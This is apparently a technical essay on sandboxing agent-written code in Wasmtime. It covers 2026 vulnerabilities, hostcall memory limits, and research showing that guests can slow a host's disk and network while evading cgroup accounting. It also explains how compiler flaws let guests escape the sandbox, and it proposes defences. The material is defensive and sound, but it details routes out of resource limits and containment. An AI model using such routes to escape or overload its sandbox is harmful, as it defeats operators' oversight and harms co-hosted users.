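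1. When a guest calls the host, Wasmtime sets the allowance for that call to 128 MiB.
2. As Wasmtime copies each string or list out of linear memory, it deducts the size from the allowance.
3. If the allowance runs out, Wasmtime stops the guest.
4. The next call starts with the full 128 MiB again.

In March 2026, *Consume hostcall fuel when buffering stream data in the host* (alexcrichton, 2026) made the deductions more accurate by counting the space a value takes up on the host instead of in the guest. The difference can be large for short values. For example, the record of a string's location and length takes up 8 bytes in a typical guest but 24 bytes in a Rust program on a 64-bit machine.

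### Patched versions that still needed configuring

Any new limit can break a program that used to work. A guest that writes 200 MiB to a file in one call would fail under the new default, although it could write the same data in two calls. The developers accepted this risk in version 42 but not in updates to older versions, which operators expect to install without trouble. In those updates, alexcrichton set very high limits, such as 2 GiB, so that existing programs would keep working.

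These updates therefore gave operators the settings but little protection by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4 and 41.0.4 as versions that include the fix but don't prevent the problem in their default configuration. To prevent it, the embedder also has to lower the limits.

Software that checks for known flaws can easily miss this, because it usually compares version numbers and doesn't look at settings. GitLab lists upgrading as the solution, even though the advisory on the same page tells embedders to adjust the limits. Its list of affected versions also leaves out 41.0.0 to 41.0.3, which didn't have the fix. Operators who install Wasmtime from a Linux distribution may not have the fix either. Debian has fixed the flaw in testing and unstable but still lists the package in trixie, its stable release,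 as vulnerable.

The developers don't expect embedders to adjust the limits in version 42 or later. That expectation is reasonable for a server that runs a few large programs, but the defaults are generous for agents' scripts. A Datasette interpreter has at most 16 MiB of linear memory, but by default a single call may copy eight times that amount to the host. A script that averages a column needs to pass only a path and a few lines of text, so an operator could lower hostcall fuel to 1 MiB without affecting it. Like caps on linear memory, these allowances add up when many instances run at once.

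### Host functions that embedders write

The advisory also applies to host functions that embedders write. Any such function that a component can call with a string or a list had the same problem with large copies. Agents' tools are often functions of this kind, such as ToolPro's single import and the query function in Datasette's plugin.

Hostcall fuel limits what a component can pass to these functions, but it does not cover several other ways a guest can make the host allocate memory. The developers think many embedders will need nothing more than hostcall fuel, but they still recommend that embedders check every function for such allocations and limit or track the memory.

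One is data that a host function keeps between calls. Wasmtime resets the allowance with every call and leaves it to the host to limit what it retains. Suppose a tool lets an agent save notes, which the application keeps in memory. A 1 MiB note uses less than 1% of the allowance, but after 1,000 such notes the application holds almost 1 GiB. The tool has to track each agent's total and reject new notes once the agent reaches its limit.

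Hostcall fuel doesn't count data that the host returns to the guest, because that data is already in the host's memory. If a database query finds 500,000 rows of 200 bytes each, a simple query tool collects 100 MB of results before the guest receives any of them. The cap on linear memory may then stop the results from reaching the guest, but the host has already allocated the space. A limit on the number of rows would prevent this if the tool applies it while reading from the database, not afterwards.

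A function can also use far more memory than its input occupies. Many tools take their arguments as JSON, and the objects a program creates from JSON are often several times as large as the text. An image tool might expand a compressed 1 MiB file to 100 MiB. In such cases the embedder has to limit the size of the expanded data, for example by checking an image's dimensions before decoding it.

Hostcall fuel applies to calls from components, so plain modules need particular care. The embedder's code copies the data out of a plain module's memory, so it should check the length before allocating anything.

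Developers now use coding agents for much of their programming, so agents may even write some of these functions. A function can pass every test and still have no limit on what it stores, so an embedder should test it with inputs larger than any it expects.

### Crashes and leaks

A limit protects the host only if the host responds properly when a guest reaches it. The February releases also fixed a flaw in Wasmtime's handling of HTTP headers, CVE-2026-27572. According to *Wasmtime can panic when adding excessive fields to a `wasi:http/types.fields` instance*, an entry in the Julia programming language's security database, Wasmtime kept the headers in a data structure with a maximum capacity. When a program exceeds that capacity, the structure panics, which is how Rust code stops after an error it can't handle. Wasmtime didn't prevent the panic, so a guest could cause it in the host. The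 fixed versions trap the guest instead.

The structure had a fixed maximum, so more memory would not have helped. A cgroup wouldn't have prevented the crash either, because the process could panic while well within its memory limit.

Wasmtime had a similar flaw in its handling of tables, even though the limiter can restrict their size. According to Julia's *wasmtime has a panic when allocating a table*, Wasmtime panicked when it tried to create a table larger than the machine's address space. The flaw affected the default allocator, which obtains memory as guests need it. The alternative, the pooling allocator, wasn't affected because it sets aside space in advance and allows only much smaller tables. Versions 36.0.8, 43.0.2 and 44.0.1 fixed the flaw.

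In June 2026, the developers disclosed a leak, a flaw in which a program fails to release something it no longer needs. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-54786*, Wasmtime's version of WASI 0.1 kept two tables of open files, one for the guest's file descriptors and one for the host's own records. One operation updated the guest's table but didn't close the old file in the host's table, so the guest had one fewer open file while the host still had the same number.

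These files stayed open until the application discarded the store. That could exhaust the host's memory or, more likely, reach its limit on open files. Many Linux systems allow a process only 1,024 open files by default, and all the instances in the process share that limit. A limit of a million handles is far too high to keep the process from reaching it.

RustSec's *Leak in WASIp1 fd_renumber implementation*, an entry in a database of Rust software flaws, rates the leak low severity, at 2.3 out of 10. This seems fair for a server that creates a new store for each short request, because the leaked files close within seconds. The risk is greater for an application that keeps an agent's interpreter alive for hours. Applications that gave their guests no files were not vulnerable, which supports the case for granting each guest only what it needs. Versions 24.0.10, 36.0.11, 44.0.3 and 45.0.2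 close the files properly.

### Streams in WASI 0.3

WASI 0.3 gave guests new ways to make the host allocate memory. Its native asynchronous calls use streams, which deliver data in pieces as it becomes available, and futures, which stand for a single result that isn't ready yet. The host has to keep a record of each stream and future, and sometimes hold their data too.

The developers expected this to cause problems. In an August 2025 request, dicej listed streams and futures among the objects that use host memory. In March 2026, three months before the release of WASI 0.3.0, alexcrichton extended hostcall fuel to streams between two guests, because Wasmtime copies that data through the host's memory.

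Even so, RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* reports that a guest could control how much of the host's heap Wasmtime allocated for a stream. Version 46.0.0 introduced the flaw, and 46.0.3 and 47.0.4 fixed it. Version 46 was also the first to run WASI 0.3 components by default. The flaw's severity score is 6.9 out of 10, the same as that of CVE-2026-27204.

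The new interface therefore reopened a kind of flaw that the developers had fixed in February by limiting buffers whose size the guest could choose. The earlier fix didn't cover the new interface because Wasmtime has no single budget for everything the host allocates on a guest's behalf. It limits particular ways a guest can make the host allocate memory, and each new way needs its own limit. In KeyKOS, by contrast, a program had to obtain all its storage from a space bank, so a new feature couldn't bypass the bank's limit.

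Debian lists nine further denial-of-service flaws in Wasmtime from 2026, eight of which first appeared in version 46.0.0. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that WASI 0.3 support introduced several of them, since a new version usually contains many unrelated changes. Version 48.0.4 fixed two of these eight, and 48.0.6 fixed the other six. An operator who doesn't need WASI 0.3 can reduce the risk by switching it off until it has been in use for longer.

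Wasmtime now has several limits for components and asynchronous calls. By default, a store can have up to 64 fibers, the separate call stacks that asynchronous calls run on, and Wasmtime returns an error if a guest needs more. The embedder can also limit the size of the table that records streams, futures and unfinished tasks. This table is separate from the one for files and other host resources, so an embedder who has limited only the host resource table should also limit this one before any guest starts.

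Another limit allows 100,000 places in the tables that hold components' handles. It counts all the places the host has created, including empty ones. When an instance gives up a handle, it can reuse the place, but other instances in the store can't. If two instances each need up to 600 handles, but never at the same time, together they still need a limit of 1,200.

### Estimating the total for one instance

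An embedder can combine these limits into a rough estimate of how much memory one instance can cause the host to use. The figures below are for a sandbox that runs short scripts, assuming that the host's record of each handle takes 200 bytes and that the application allows four unfinished calls at a time.

| Memory | With Wasmtime 42's defaults | With lower limits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | No limit | 64 MiB |
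| Tables | No limit on their size | 10,000 elements, or less than 0.1 MiB |
| Handles | 1 million, or about 191 MiB | 1,000, or about 0.2 MiB |
| Data copied for unfinished calls | 4 × 128 MiB = 512 MiB | 4 × 4 MiB = 16 MiB |
| Data that host functions keep | No limit | 8 MiB |
| Total | No limit | About 88 MiB |

With the lower limits, linear memory makes up almost three quarters of the total. With the defaults, handles and copied data alone could use about 700 MiB, even if the embedder capped linear memory at 64 MiB.

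The real total could be higher than 88 MiB. Some handles refer to objects much larger than 200 bytes, such as a network connection with its own buffers, and the estimate excludes compiled code and the memory host functions use while running. An embedder can check the estimate by running a demanding script and comparing the process's memory use before, during and after.

The estimate also assumes that every limit works, but the stream flaw shows that this isn't guaranteed. An operator who gives each agent its own process can set a memory cgroup somewhat above the estimate, such as 150 MiB. If a guest then causes heap allocations that Wasmtime doesn't limit, the kernel stops that agent's process before it can use up the machine's memory.

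## Whether disk, network and kernel work can be charged to the instance that caused it

An operating system limit works only if Linux charges each piece of work to the process that caused it. Memory is usually easy to charge because a process has to request it. Disk and network work is harder to charge because the kernel often does it later or in its own threads. In the CSV example, the kernel may write the result to disk after the instance has ended.

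The most detailed measurements are in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, August 2025). In one test, a Wasm guest that appeared to use about 10% of the CPU cut another program's write speed from 237.50 to 0.10 MB per second. Yu and colleagues conclude that cgroups help against such guests but are not enough. This conclusion is less well supported than the slowdown itself, because they describe no test with a cgroup limit in force.

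### Tracing WASI functions to system calls

Yu and colleagues began with the source code of Wasmtime and Wasmer. They wanted to know which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a guest can cause through each WASI function. Their analysis had four steps:

1. They translated each runtime's source code, including the parts in assembly language, into one intermediate form that software can analyse.
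2. They worked out which functions call which. Rust programs often choose a function only while running, so the analysis had to narrow down the possible choices.
3. Starting from each WASI function, they followed every chain of calls until it reached a system call or an external library.
4. They checked whether values supplied by the guest could affect the values that the kernel receives.

The analysis found that guests of both runtimes can cause system calls that open, read, write and delete files and start threads, and that Wasmer's guests can also send network data. Because the analysis sometimes includes paths that the program never takes, and doesn't show how much harm each call can do, Yu and colleagues tested the calls.

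### What one guest did to the rest of the machine

The tests ran Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2 on a single PC with 16 GB of memory, a 1 TB hard disk and a gigabit network card. In each test, a guest repeated one kind of operation while standard benchmark programs measured how fast the rest of the machine could use the disk or the network. The results for Wasmtime are below, with the benchmark's speeds in MB per second.

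| What the guest did | Guest's CPU use | CPU not idle | Benchmark reads | Benchmark writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.34% | 456.36 | 237.50 |
| Forced data onto the disk | 10.14% | 24.87% | 28.09 | 0.10 |
| Created and deleted files | 4.45% | 15.46% | 6.48 | 4.08 |
| Wrote small blocks | 2.31% | 12.15% | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Wrote large blocks | 0.88% | 14.12% | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Read small blocks | 99.89% | 100% | 96.03 | 54.22 |
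| Read large blocks | 0.09% | 41.59% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The kernel normally collects written data in memory and writes it to disk in batches, which is much faster than writing each piece separately. A program can instead force the kernel to write its data immediately. Databases do this so that a power cut can't destroy a record they have just saved. When the guest continually forced immediate writes, the benchmark's writes became about 2,400 times slower.

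Creating and deleting files cut disk speed by more than 98% in both runtimes. Yu and colleagues report a drop of over 99% in Wasmtime, but the drop calculated from their figures is 98.6% for reads and 98.3% for writes.

Reading large blocks had the worst effect, leaving the benchmark with almost no disk access. Granting a folder as read-only therefore protects its contents but not the speed of the disk.

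Yu and colleagues tested network use only in Wasmer. Large TCP sends cut the benchmark's bandwidth from about 875 to 62 Mbit per second, while the guest used less than 3% of the CPU. Small TCP sends reduced the benchmark's bandwidth by only about 1%, but the guest used 99% of the CPU.

They say they left Wasmtime out because its guests couldn't open connections themselves. WASI 0.2 and 0.3 have functions for this, so an operator who grants network access in a current version of Wasmtime can't rely on that restriction.

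### Work charged to the wrong account

Yu and colleagues distinguish between resources a guest uses itself and work it pushes onto other parts of the system. When a guest computes in a loop, Linux charges the processor time to the guest's process. If the guest instead makes the kernel tidy up the disk, it may cause just as much work, but a kernel thread does it, so the guest's process appears almost idle.

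In 2019, Gao, Gu and colleagues, in *Houdini’s Escape*, described how containers can avoid their cgroup limits in the same way. Linux puts a new process in its parent's cgroup, so a container can't escape by starting more processes. But its activity can also lead to work elsewhere:

- The kernel may start a helper program, which belongs to the kernel's cgroup and not the container's.
- Kernel threads may do the work, for example when they write delayed data to disk.
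- A system service, such as the one that keeps the machine's logs, may have to react to what the container does.
- The processor may handle network data in an interrupt, a short break from whatever program is running. Linux doesn't charge all of this time to the program that caused it.

Kernel work matters most for guests with network access. Khalid, Rozner and colleagues (2018) designed Iron, a system to isolate the processor time that containers spend on network traffic.

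Charging is even harder when many Wasm instances share a process, because Linux charges disk work to a whole process at best. The runtime can identify which instance made each call, but it doesn't observe the kernel work that results. A complete account would need information from both the runtime and the kernel.

### Whether cgroups would have prevented the slowdowns

Yu and colleagues compare the guest's CPU use with that of the whole machine, and infer from the difference that cgroups fall short. Their published instructions for repeating the tests include steps for measuring an idle machine and then running each kind of guest, but no step that sets a limit.

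A limit would probably have worked in several of the tests. Linux charged almost all the processor time to the guest that read small blocks, so a CPU cgroup would have slowed it down. A disk cgroup counts bytes and operations, which a guest uses up when it reads or writes large blocks. Yu and colleagues expect disk limits to reduce this kind of harm. Large network sends are also easy to limit if the guest has its own network interface. A cap of 100 Mbit/s on the guest would have left more than 750 Mbit/s for everyone else.

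Forced writes are harder to deal with, because their cost depends little on how much data they carry. Suppose each one occupies a hard disk for 10 milliseconds. A hundred of them take

100 × 10 ms = 1,000 ms = 1 second

of the disk's time, even if they contain only 100 kilobytes in total. A limit on bytes would hardly notice them. A limit on operations per second comes closer, though one request from the guest may lead to several operations on the disk.

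Gao and colleagues tested forced writes from a container that had limits on its CPU, memory and disk use and was tied to particular processor cores. By repeatedly forcing data onto the disk, the container cut a neighbour's sequential writes on a hard disk to 2% of their normal speed. The container's own account showed no disk traffic, so its disk limit never took effect.

This supports Yu and colleagues, but the two tests forced writes differently. Gao and colleagues used a system-wide forced write, so the kernel also wrote out data belonging to other containers. The guests in the Wasm study could force writes only for particular files. Gao and colleagues' containers also ran under cgroups version 1, which can't charge delayed writes to the cgroup that produced the data. Version 2 can do this on file systems that support it, such as ext4 and XFS. On a machine that uses version 2, a guest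 that forces its own data to disk may therefore be charged for more of the work than Gao and colleagues' container was.

Even if the kernel charged every byte correctly, it still wouldn't account for the time other programs spend waiting. Many file systems record changes in a shared journal before making them, so that a crash can't leave the disk inconsistent. When one program forces a write to disk, other programs can have to wait for the journal.

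The most dramatic result in Gao and colleagues' study, in which a container caused about 200 times as much processor work as its limit allowed, probably doesn't apply to Wasm. The extra work came from the way Linux handled crashing programs, but when a Wasm guest traps, the runtime stops the guest and its own process keeps running. Some of the other ways for a container to exceed its limits may no longer work either, since Gao reports in *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups* that developers have fixed several flaws in container software since the original study.

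### How much of the extra CPU use was real

During forced writes in Wasmtime, the guest used 10.14% of the CPU, and the machine was busy or waiting 24.87% of the time. Yu and colleagues treat the difference, about 15%, as processor work that Linux charged to something other than the guest. The subtraction is valid only if both figures are percentages of the same quantity.

Yu and colleagues measured the guest with the tool pidstat. According to its manual page, *pidstat(1)*, 100% normally means one fully used processor, and the tool reports a share of the whole machine only if the user selects an option. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they selected it, but their results suggest they did. When the guest's figure was close to 100%, the whole machine had no idle time, which would hardly be possible if the guest had filled only one of the PC's 16 logical processors. If they used the same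 setting throughout, the two figures are in the same unit.

The larger problem is that the figure for the whole machine's processor use may include time spent waiting, because it is 100% minus the idle figure from dstat. The manual page for the current version, *pcp-dstat(1)*, lists waiting separately from idle time. According to *proc_stat(5)* in the Linux manual, this category covers time spent waiting for disk and similar operations, but it isn't reliable, partly because a processor doesn't actually wait and can run another program in the meantime.

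So most of the extra 15% may be time that other guests could have used. Gao and colleagues also found a huge amount of waiting time in their test of forced writes, and they note that other work can still use that time.

The results for large reads make this explanation more likely. The guest used 0.09% of the CPU, yet more than 41% of the machine's processor time wasn't idle, which on this PC amounts to between six and seven logical processors. Reading from a single hard disk is unlikely to keep the kernel computing for that long, so several threads were probably waiting for the disk. If the benchmark ran during the same measurement, the figure would also include its own work and waiting.

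The network results are better evidence of CPU work not charged to the guest that caused it, because sending data doesn't involve waiting for the disk. With UDP, the machine used about 12% more CPU than the guest's own share. Some of that extra use may belong to the network benchmark. Measuring the kernel's threads and interrupts directly would show how much the guest caused.

None of this affects the disk speeds, which the benchmark measured directly. CPU limits also remain a poor defence against forced writes. If the guest's 10% was a share of the whole machine, the guest used about 1.6 processors, and a limit of one processor would have slowed it by less than half. If the 10% was a share of one processor, that limit would have had no effect.

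### A hard disk and an unusual grant

A hard disk has to move a mechanical arm and wait for the right part of the disk to come round. At 7,200 revolutions per minute, a common speed, it turns 120 times a second, so it can handle only about a hundred scattered operations a second. An SSD has no moving parts and handles thousands. Yu and colleagues didn't test an SSD, though most cloud servers use them.

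Gao and colleagues tested both an Amazon server with an SSD and a PC with a hard disk. The neighbour's sequential writes fell to 13% of their normal speed on the server and 2% on the PC. The two machines differed in other ways, so the disk may not account for the whole difference. A hard disk probably exaggerates the problem without being its only cause, since even the drop on the SSD would be serious for most services.

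The Wasm study's baseline of 456 MB per second is also somewhat suspect, because a single hard disk can rarely read that fast. The kernel probably supplied part of the data from its cache in memory. If so, the benchmark may have lost the benefit of the cache as well as access to the disk, and the percentages would overstate how much the guest slowed the disk itself.

The disk results discussed so far require access only to an ordinary folder. Another group of tests gave the guest access to device files, through which Linux programs use hardware and kernel services as if they were files. In Wasmtime, one such guest reduced the machine's rate of random number generation by 92%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the guest using up the kernel's supply of randomness, which would make other programs wait. But since version 5.6, Linux has made programs wait for randomness only during a short period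 after start-up, and the test machine ran version 6.8. The guest was also using nearly all the CPU, which alone could explain the drop.

They also warn that a guest with access to device files could use up the limited number of terminal sessions and prevent administrators from logging in. Wasmer doesn't let an operator grant the device folder directly, but the operator can still expose it by mapping it to another name. Agent code almost never needs device files, so an operator can avoid these problems by granting only a work folder.

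### What has changed since the tests

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the study or a reply to it. The materials are public, and running all the tests takes about four hours. USENIX Security, which accepted the paper, requires materials to be available for every accepted paper, so their publication doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the results. Repeating the study with cgroup limits and an SSD would settle much of the uncertainty.

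Yu and colleagues reported their findings to the runtimes' security teams and discussed possible fixes with them. Both runtimes have changed substantially since the tests. Wasmtime's developers introduced new limits in February 2026, and RustSec's *Guest-controlled resource exhaustion in WASI implementations* (2026) lists 24.0.6 as the first release in the tested 24.0 series to include them. These limits cap how much memory the host allocates, but not how often a guest forces data onto the disk or creates a file. The disk results therefore probably still apply to current versions, though the exact figures may not.

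### Giving the guest no disk

The simplest remedy is to give the script no access to any folder. To average a column, for example, an application can read the CSV file itself, pass the text to the script as input and take the answer from the script's output. The application then does one read of a known size, whatever the script does. ToolPro and the Datasette plugin already run agents' code without access to the host's files.

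Output still needs a limit. Willison's early experiment stored printed text in a temporary file, and Yu and colleagues warn that a guest can make the runtime write a large number of log entries. Gao and colleagues found that logging caused by a container used an extra 5% to 20% of CPU time and wrote about 2 MB per second to disk, none of which counted towards the container's limits. Akamai deals with this with little overhead by dropping messages after the first 10 MiB.

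### Keeping files in memory

Many programs won't run without a folder for their files. An operator can give them one that exists only in memory, so that forced writes and deleted files never reach the disk. How this affects the memory limits depends on where in memory the files are kept.

If the kernel provides the folder through the Linux file system tmpfs, the operator can limit its size and number of files. Linux normally charges the memory these files use to the cgroup of the process that wrote the data. When memory runs short, the kernel may move some of the files to disk, so the operator should turn off swapping for this folder if guests might be hostile.

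The embedder can also keep the files on the host process's heap, but it then has to limit their total size. This total must include the records for each file, or a guest could fill the heap with empty files.

Putting a small file system inside the guest's linear memory gives the most accurate accounting of each instance's file work. Ordinary reads and writes need no host calls, and the existing caps on linear memory and fuel cover both the files and the work of managing them. The developer has to build the file system into the program or into a component around it.

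Memory is much scarcer than disk space, however. Take the earlier machine with 56 GiB for instances, each with a cap of 256 MiB. It had room for 224. If each instance also gets 64 MiB for files, the machine has room for only

57,344 MiB ÷ (256 MiB + 64 MiB) = 179 instances.

Keeping files in memory is reasonable for short scripts, but it takes far too much memory for agents working on software projects, whose container images averaged 3.5 GB in Zheng and colleagues' tasks. The files also disappear with the instance, so the application has to copy any results it wants to keep. It can do this once, after checking their size.

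### Quotas and forced writes

A quota can stop guests that need lasting files from filling the disk. But it limits only how much a guest has stored at any one time, not how often the guest creates and deletes files. The guest in the second disk test could therefore have stayed within a small quota and still caused the same slowdown.

A more direct solution for forced writes is for the embedder to supply a version of the function that lets the kernel choose when to write the data. A power cut might then destroy a file that should already have been safe on disk, but this rarely matters for a temporary work folder, since the agent can run the script again.

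Wasmer's results give some idea of the benefit. One of its two functions for forcing data onto the disk only waited for earlier writes to finish. A guest that called it continually reduced the benchmark's writes to 62.85 MB per second, compared with 0.10 MB per second in Wasmtime. The drop in Wasmer was still large, but the guest was using all the CPU and Linux correctly charged that use to it, so a CPU limit would probably have prevented much of the drop.

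### Limiting how often a guest can call the host

A rate limit covers calls that the host can neither refuse altogether nor make harmless. A common method works like an allowance. The guest may save up to *B* calls and receives *r* new ones each second, so in *t* seconds it can make at most

*B* + *r* × *t* calls.

With *B* = 5 and *r* = 2, the limit allows 125 calls in the first minute. The operator can set separate allowances for different kinds of call, so a script can read a file thousands of times but force data onto the disk only occasionally.

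The allowance should belong to the agent and not to the instance, or the agent could get a new one by starting another script. The operator also has to check the total. If 28 agents may each force two writes per second, and each write takes 10 milliseconds, together they can use

28 × 2 × 10 ms = 560 ms

of every second of the disk's time. That leaves less than half for everything else. On a busy machine, a single limit for all agents may be needed as well.

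Counting a guest's calls is cruder than timing them, but the count depends only on what that guest does. When one guest overloads the disk, every guest's calls take longer, so a host that charged for time would charge the other guests for a delay they didn't cause.

When a guest has used up its allowance, the host can return an error or make the guest wait. Waiting suits ordinary programs, which then run more slowly but still finish.

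Yu and colleagues suggest applying such limits to system calls, outside the runtime. They reject a complete block on these calls because too many legitimate programs need them. Limits on system calls also cover work that an embedder forgot to count, but they apply to a whole process or thread. The embedder's own code can identify which instance made the call, so limits on individual instances are better placed there.

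The hardest part is choosing the limits. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes expert knowledge, since normal use varies greatly between programs, and suggest that machine learning could identify normal patterns. *WADE* (2026) describes a system that learns to detect unusual behaviour in Wasm programs, though it mainly targets memory corruption inside the guest. Learning works best when the same program runs many times, but an agent writes a new program for nearly every task, so fixed limits based on what the disk can handle are easier to justify.

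### Monitoring inside the kernel

Linux can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel through a feature called eBPF. These programs can observe system calls and other events as they happen, without changes to the kernel's code. Yu and colleagues consider eBPF a promising way to find which process is using up a shared resource.

Observing work doesn't always show which process caused it. For example, when a kernel thread writes out data from several processes at once, the monitor has to match each part to an earlier request. Yu and colleagues think this might require extensive kernel changes and that monitoring every resource could slow the machine down, so they suggest monitoring only the most sensitive ones.

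AgentCgroup (Zheng et al.) uses eBPF, which can react within microseconds and so suits agents' short bursts of memory use. But the controls described in the paper cover processor time and memory, so AgentCgroup wouldn't detect a guest that slows down the disk.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each action an agent takes and passing it along as the action is carried out. An administrator could then match kernel events to the agent decision that led to them. For Wasm, the runtime would have to attach the identifier to each host call. The identifier would also have to stay attached when work is handed to kernel threads, which is where the accounting goes wrong now.

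Another approach is to stop instances from using the host's kernel directly. In *WaSC*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues move the system functions that Wasm programs use into a service that relies on virtualisation. They aim for stronger isolation than WASI provides, with less memory and faster start-up than containers that each have their own kernel. Like a microVM, such a service could keep much of the kernel work separate, but its disk requests would still reach the same physical disk. Yu, Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs inside microVMs exhausted the host's resources through operations that the microVM passed on. The operator therefore still needs to limit disk operations where they reach the host.

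## Whether flaws in the runtime undo its limits

Wasmtime enforces capabilities and resource limits partly with code in the host process and partly with the machine code it generates for each guest, so a mistake in either can undo a limit. In 2026 its developers disclosed six critical flaws, five of them in its compilers.

A guest that escapes has all the powers of the host process. It can exceed its fuel budget, read other instances' memory and open any file the process can open. Only limits outside the process, such as a cgroup or a microVM, still constrain it.

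Some flaws cancel one limit and leave the rest of the sandbox intact. stack.watch's list of the runtime's published flaws, *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, includes a fuel-counting mistake that let a guest run far longer than its fuel should have allowed. Version 47.0.0 introduced the mistake, and versions 48.0.3 and 49.0.1 fixed it. An operator who had also set an epoch deadline probably still had a working time limit.

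### Twelve advisories in one day

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the developers found 11 of the 12 flaws with language models. A user found the other, a minor flaw in a single version, during ordinary use.

Developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego spent three weeks on the search. They built a system in which several AI agents looked for possible flaws in Wasmtime's code, then tried to reproduce each one. The agents concentrated on the two compilers, Cranelift and Winch, and on the parts of the runtime where Rust's usual memory checks don't apply.

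Six of the 11 flaws were in the compilers, including both critical ones. When a guest reads the byte at position 5,000, the compiled code should add 5,000 to the address where linear memory starts. If the compiler gets that calculation wrong, the guest may read or overwrite the host's memory. The module is valid, so checking it beforehand doesn't reveal the compiler's error. Writing Wasmtime in Rust doesn't help much either, because Rust's checks don't cover the machine code that Wasmtime generates.

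Neither critical flaw affected a host with default settings. One was in Winch, which is used only if an embedder selects it, as OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) notes. The other was in Cranelift and affected only guests with 64-bit memories on ARM64 processors. Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, also blocked this flaw and are on by default, according to Julia's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the project's advisory.

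### Read-only files that guests could change

In May and June, the developers fixed two flaws in how Wasmtime checks file permissions. An embedder can give a guest read-only access to the files in a folder, but the first flaw let some guests erase the contents of those files. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, rated the security release high severity and delayed version 45.0.0 by a day to include the fix.

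The second involved hard links, which are additional names for an existing file. When creating or renaming a link, Wasmtime checked the guest's permissions for the folders but not for the files, according to *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A guest could therefore overwrite a file it was only allowed to read. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) lists an advisory date of 24 June and a severity of 6.5 out of 10. Versions 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1 fixed the flaw, according to RustSec's *WASI hard links and renames bypass wasmtime-wasi's FilePerms for destination* (2026).

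In both cases the guest could reach only files in folders it had been granted. stack.watch lists two worse flaws in October, each rated 8.8. The first let a guest with write access to one granted folder read and change any file available to the host process, on macOS and on Linux kernels without a newer function for opening files safely. The second let a guest on macOS or FreeBSD move the host's folders into its own. Guests could not exploit any of these flaws in sandboxes that grant no folders, which is the default for Datasette's plugin.

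The runtime's checks must work for a log of granted folders, like the one in Monperrus's prototype, to be reliable evidence of what a run could have changed. An operator who needs to protect a file can also make it read-only for the host process, so that the kernel refuses writes to it even if the runtime allows them.

### Critical flaws in October and December

Two critical flaws disclosed on 19 October were in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that one affected every type of processor and could make Cranelift confuse one value in a program with another. The other affected only ARM64 and could send a branch to the wrong place in the machine code. The maintainers had reported no attacks.

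stack.watch lists a third critical flaw from that month, outside the compilers. Wasmtime didn't properly check a type in asynchronous calls between components, so a guest could overwrite part of the host's call stack.

The most recent critical flaw, disclosed on 4 December, was again in Cranelift and could also send a jump to the wrong place. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected and doesn't restrict the flaw to one type of processor.

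| Published in 2026 | Where the flaw was | Who was exposed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Winch | Embedders who chose Winch, with a working demonstration only on ARM64 | 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 9 April | Cranelift | ARM64 hosts with Spectre protections switched off | 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| 19 October | Cranelift | All processors, in versions before 43.0.0 | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
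| 19 October | Cranelift | ARM64 hosts | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4, 50.0.0 |
| 22 October | Asynchronous calls | Embedders running untrusted components, from version 39.0.0 | 9.4 | 48.0.4, 49.0.2 |
| 4 December | Cranelift | All earlier versions | 9.8 | 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4, 51.0.1 |

The severities aren't strictly comparable, because the April scores use a newer version of the rating system than the December one.

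An attacker can exploit the October compiler flaws only if Wasmtime compiles a module the attacker controls. Agents that write Rust, as in ToolPro and Monperrus's prototype, can therefore reach such a flaw more easily than agents whose scripts run in a trusted Python interpreter, because a script can't add its own Wasm instructions.

An interpreter gives less protection against flaws in file permissions or networking, because a script can often make the same host calls through the interpreter.

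### Crashes in shared processes

stack.watch has 42 entries for October and November, and at least 15 of them describe ways to make the host panic or crash. Some applications can catch a panic and carry on, but other flaws on the list abort the process immediately.

One of the crashes affected the timeouts that Wasmtime's maintainers recommend for long host calls. In versions 46.0.0 to 48.0.5, cancelling a pending call could make the host panic. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* lists a similar flaw from early in the year.

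Wasmtime's own protections can also turn an escape into a crash. One of the April flaws let a guest make the host write text to the wrong address. With default settings, that address falls in a region Wasmtime reserves but leaves inaccessible, so the processor blocks the write and the process aborts. The other guests' data stays safe, but the abort stops every guest that shares the process.

Such crashes can also happen by accident. Suppose 20 agents each run 100 scripts, and one script in 10,000 happens to crash the runtime. If all the agents share a process, the chance that a crash interrupts them is

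1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18%.

With a process for each agent, the chance for any one of them is

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%.

A hostile guest is harder to deal with because its agent can resend the same script after every restart. The host needs a record of which instances were running at each crash so that it can refuse new work from an agent whose instances keep appearing there. The record has to be kept outside the process to survive the crash.

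### A weak boundary or a thorough search

stack.watch counts 62 flaws in Wasmtime between January and late November 2026, compared with three in 2025 and never more than eight in a year before that. Either the sandbox is much weaker than its users believed, or people are looking much harder.

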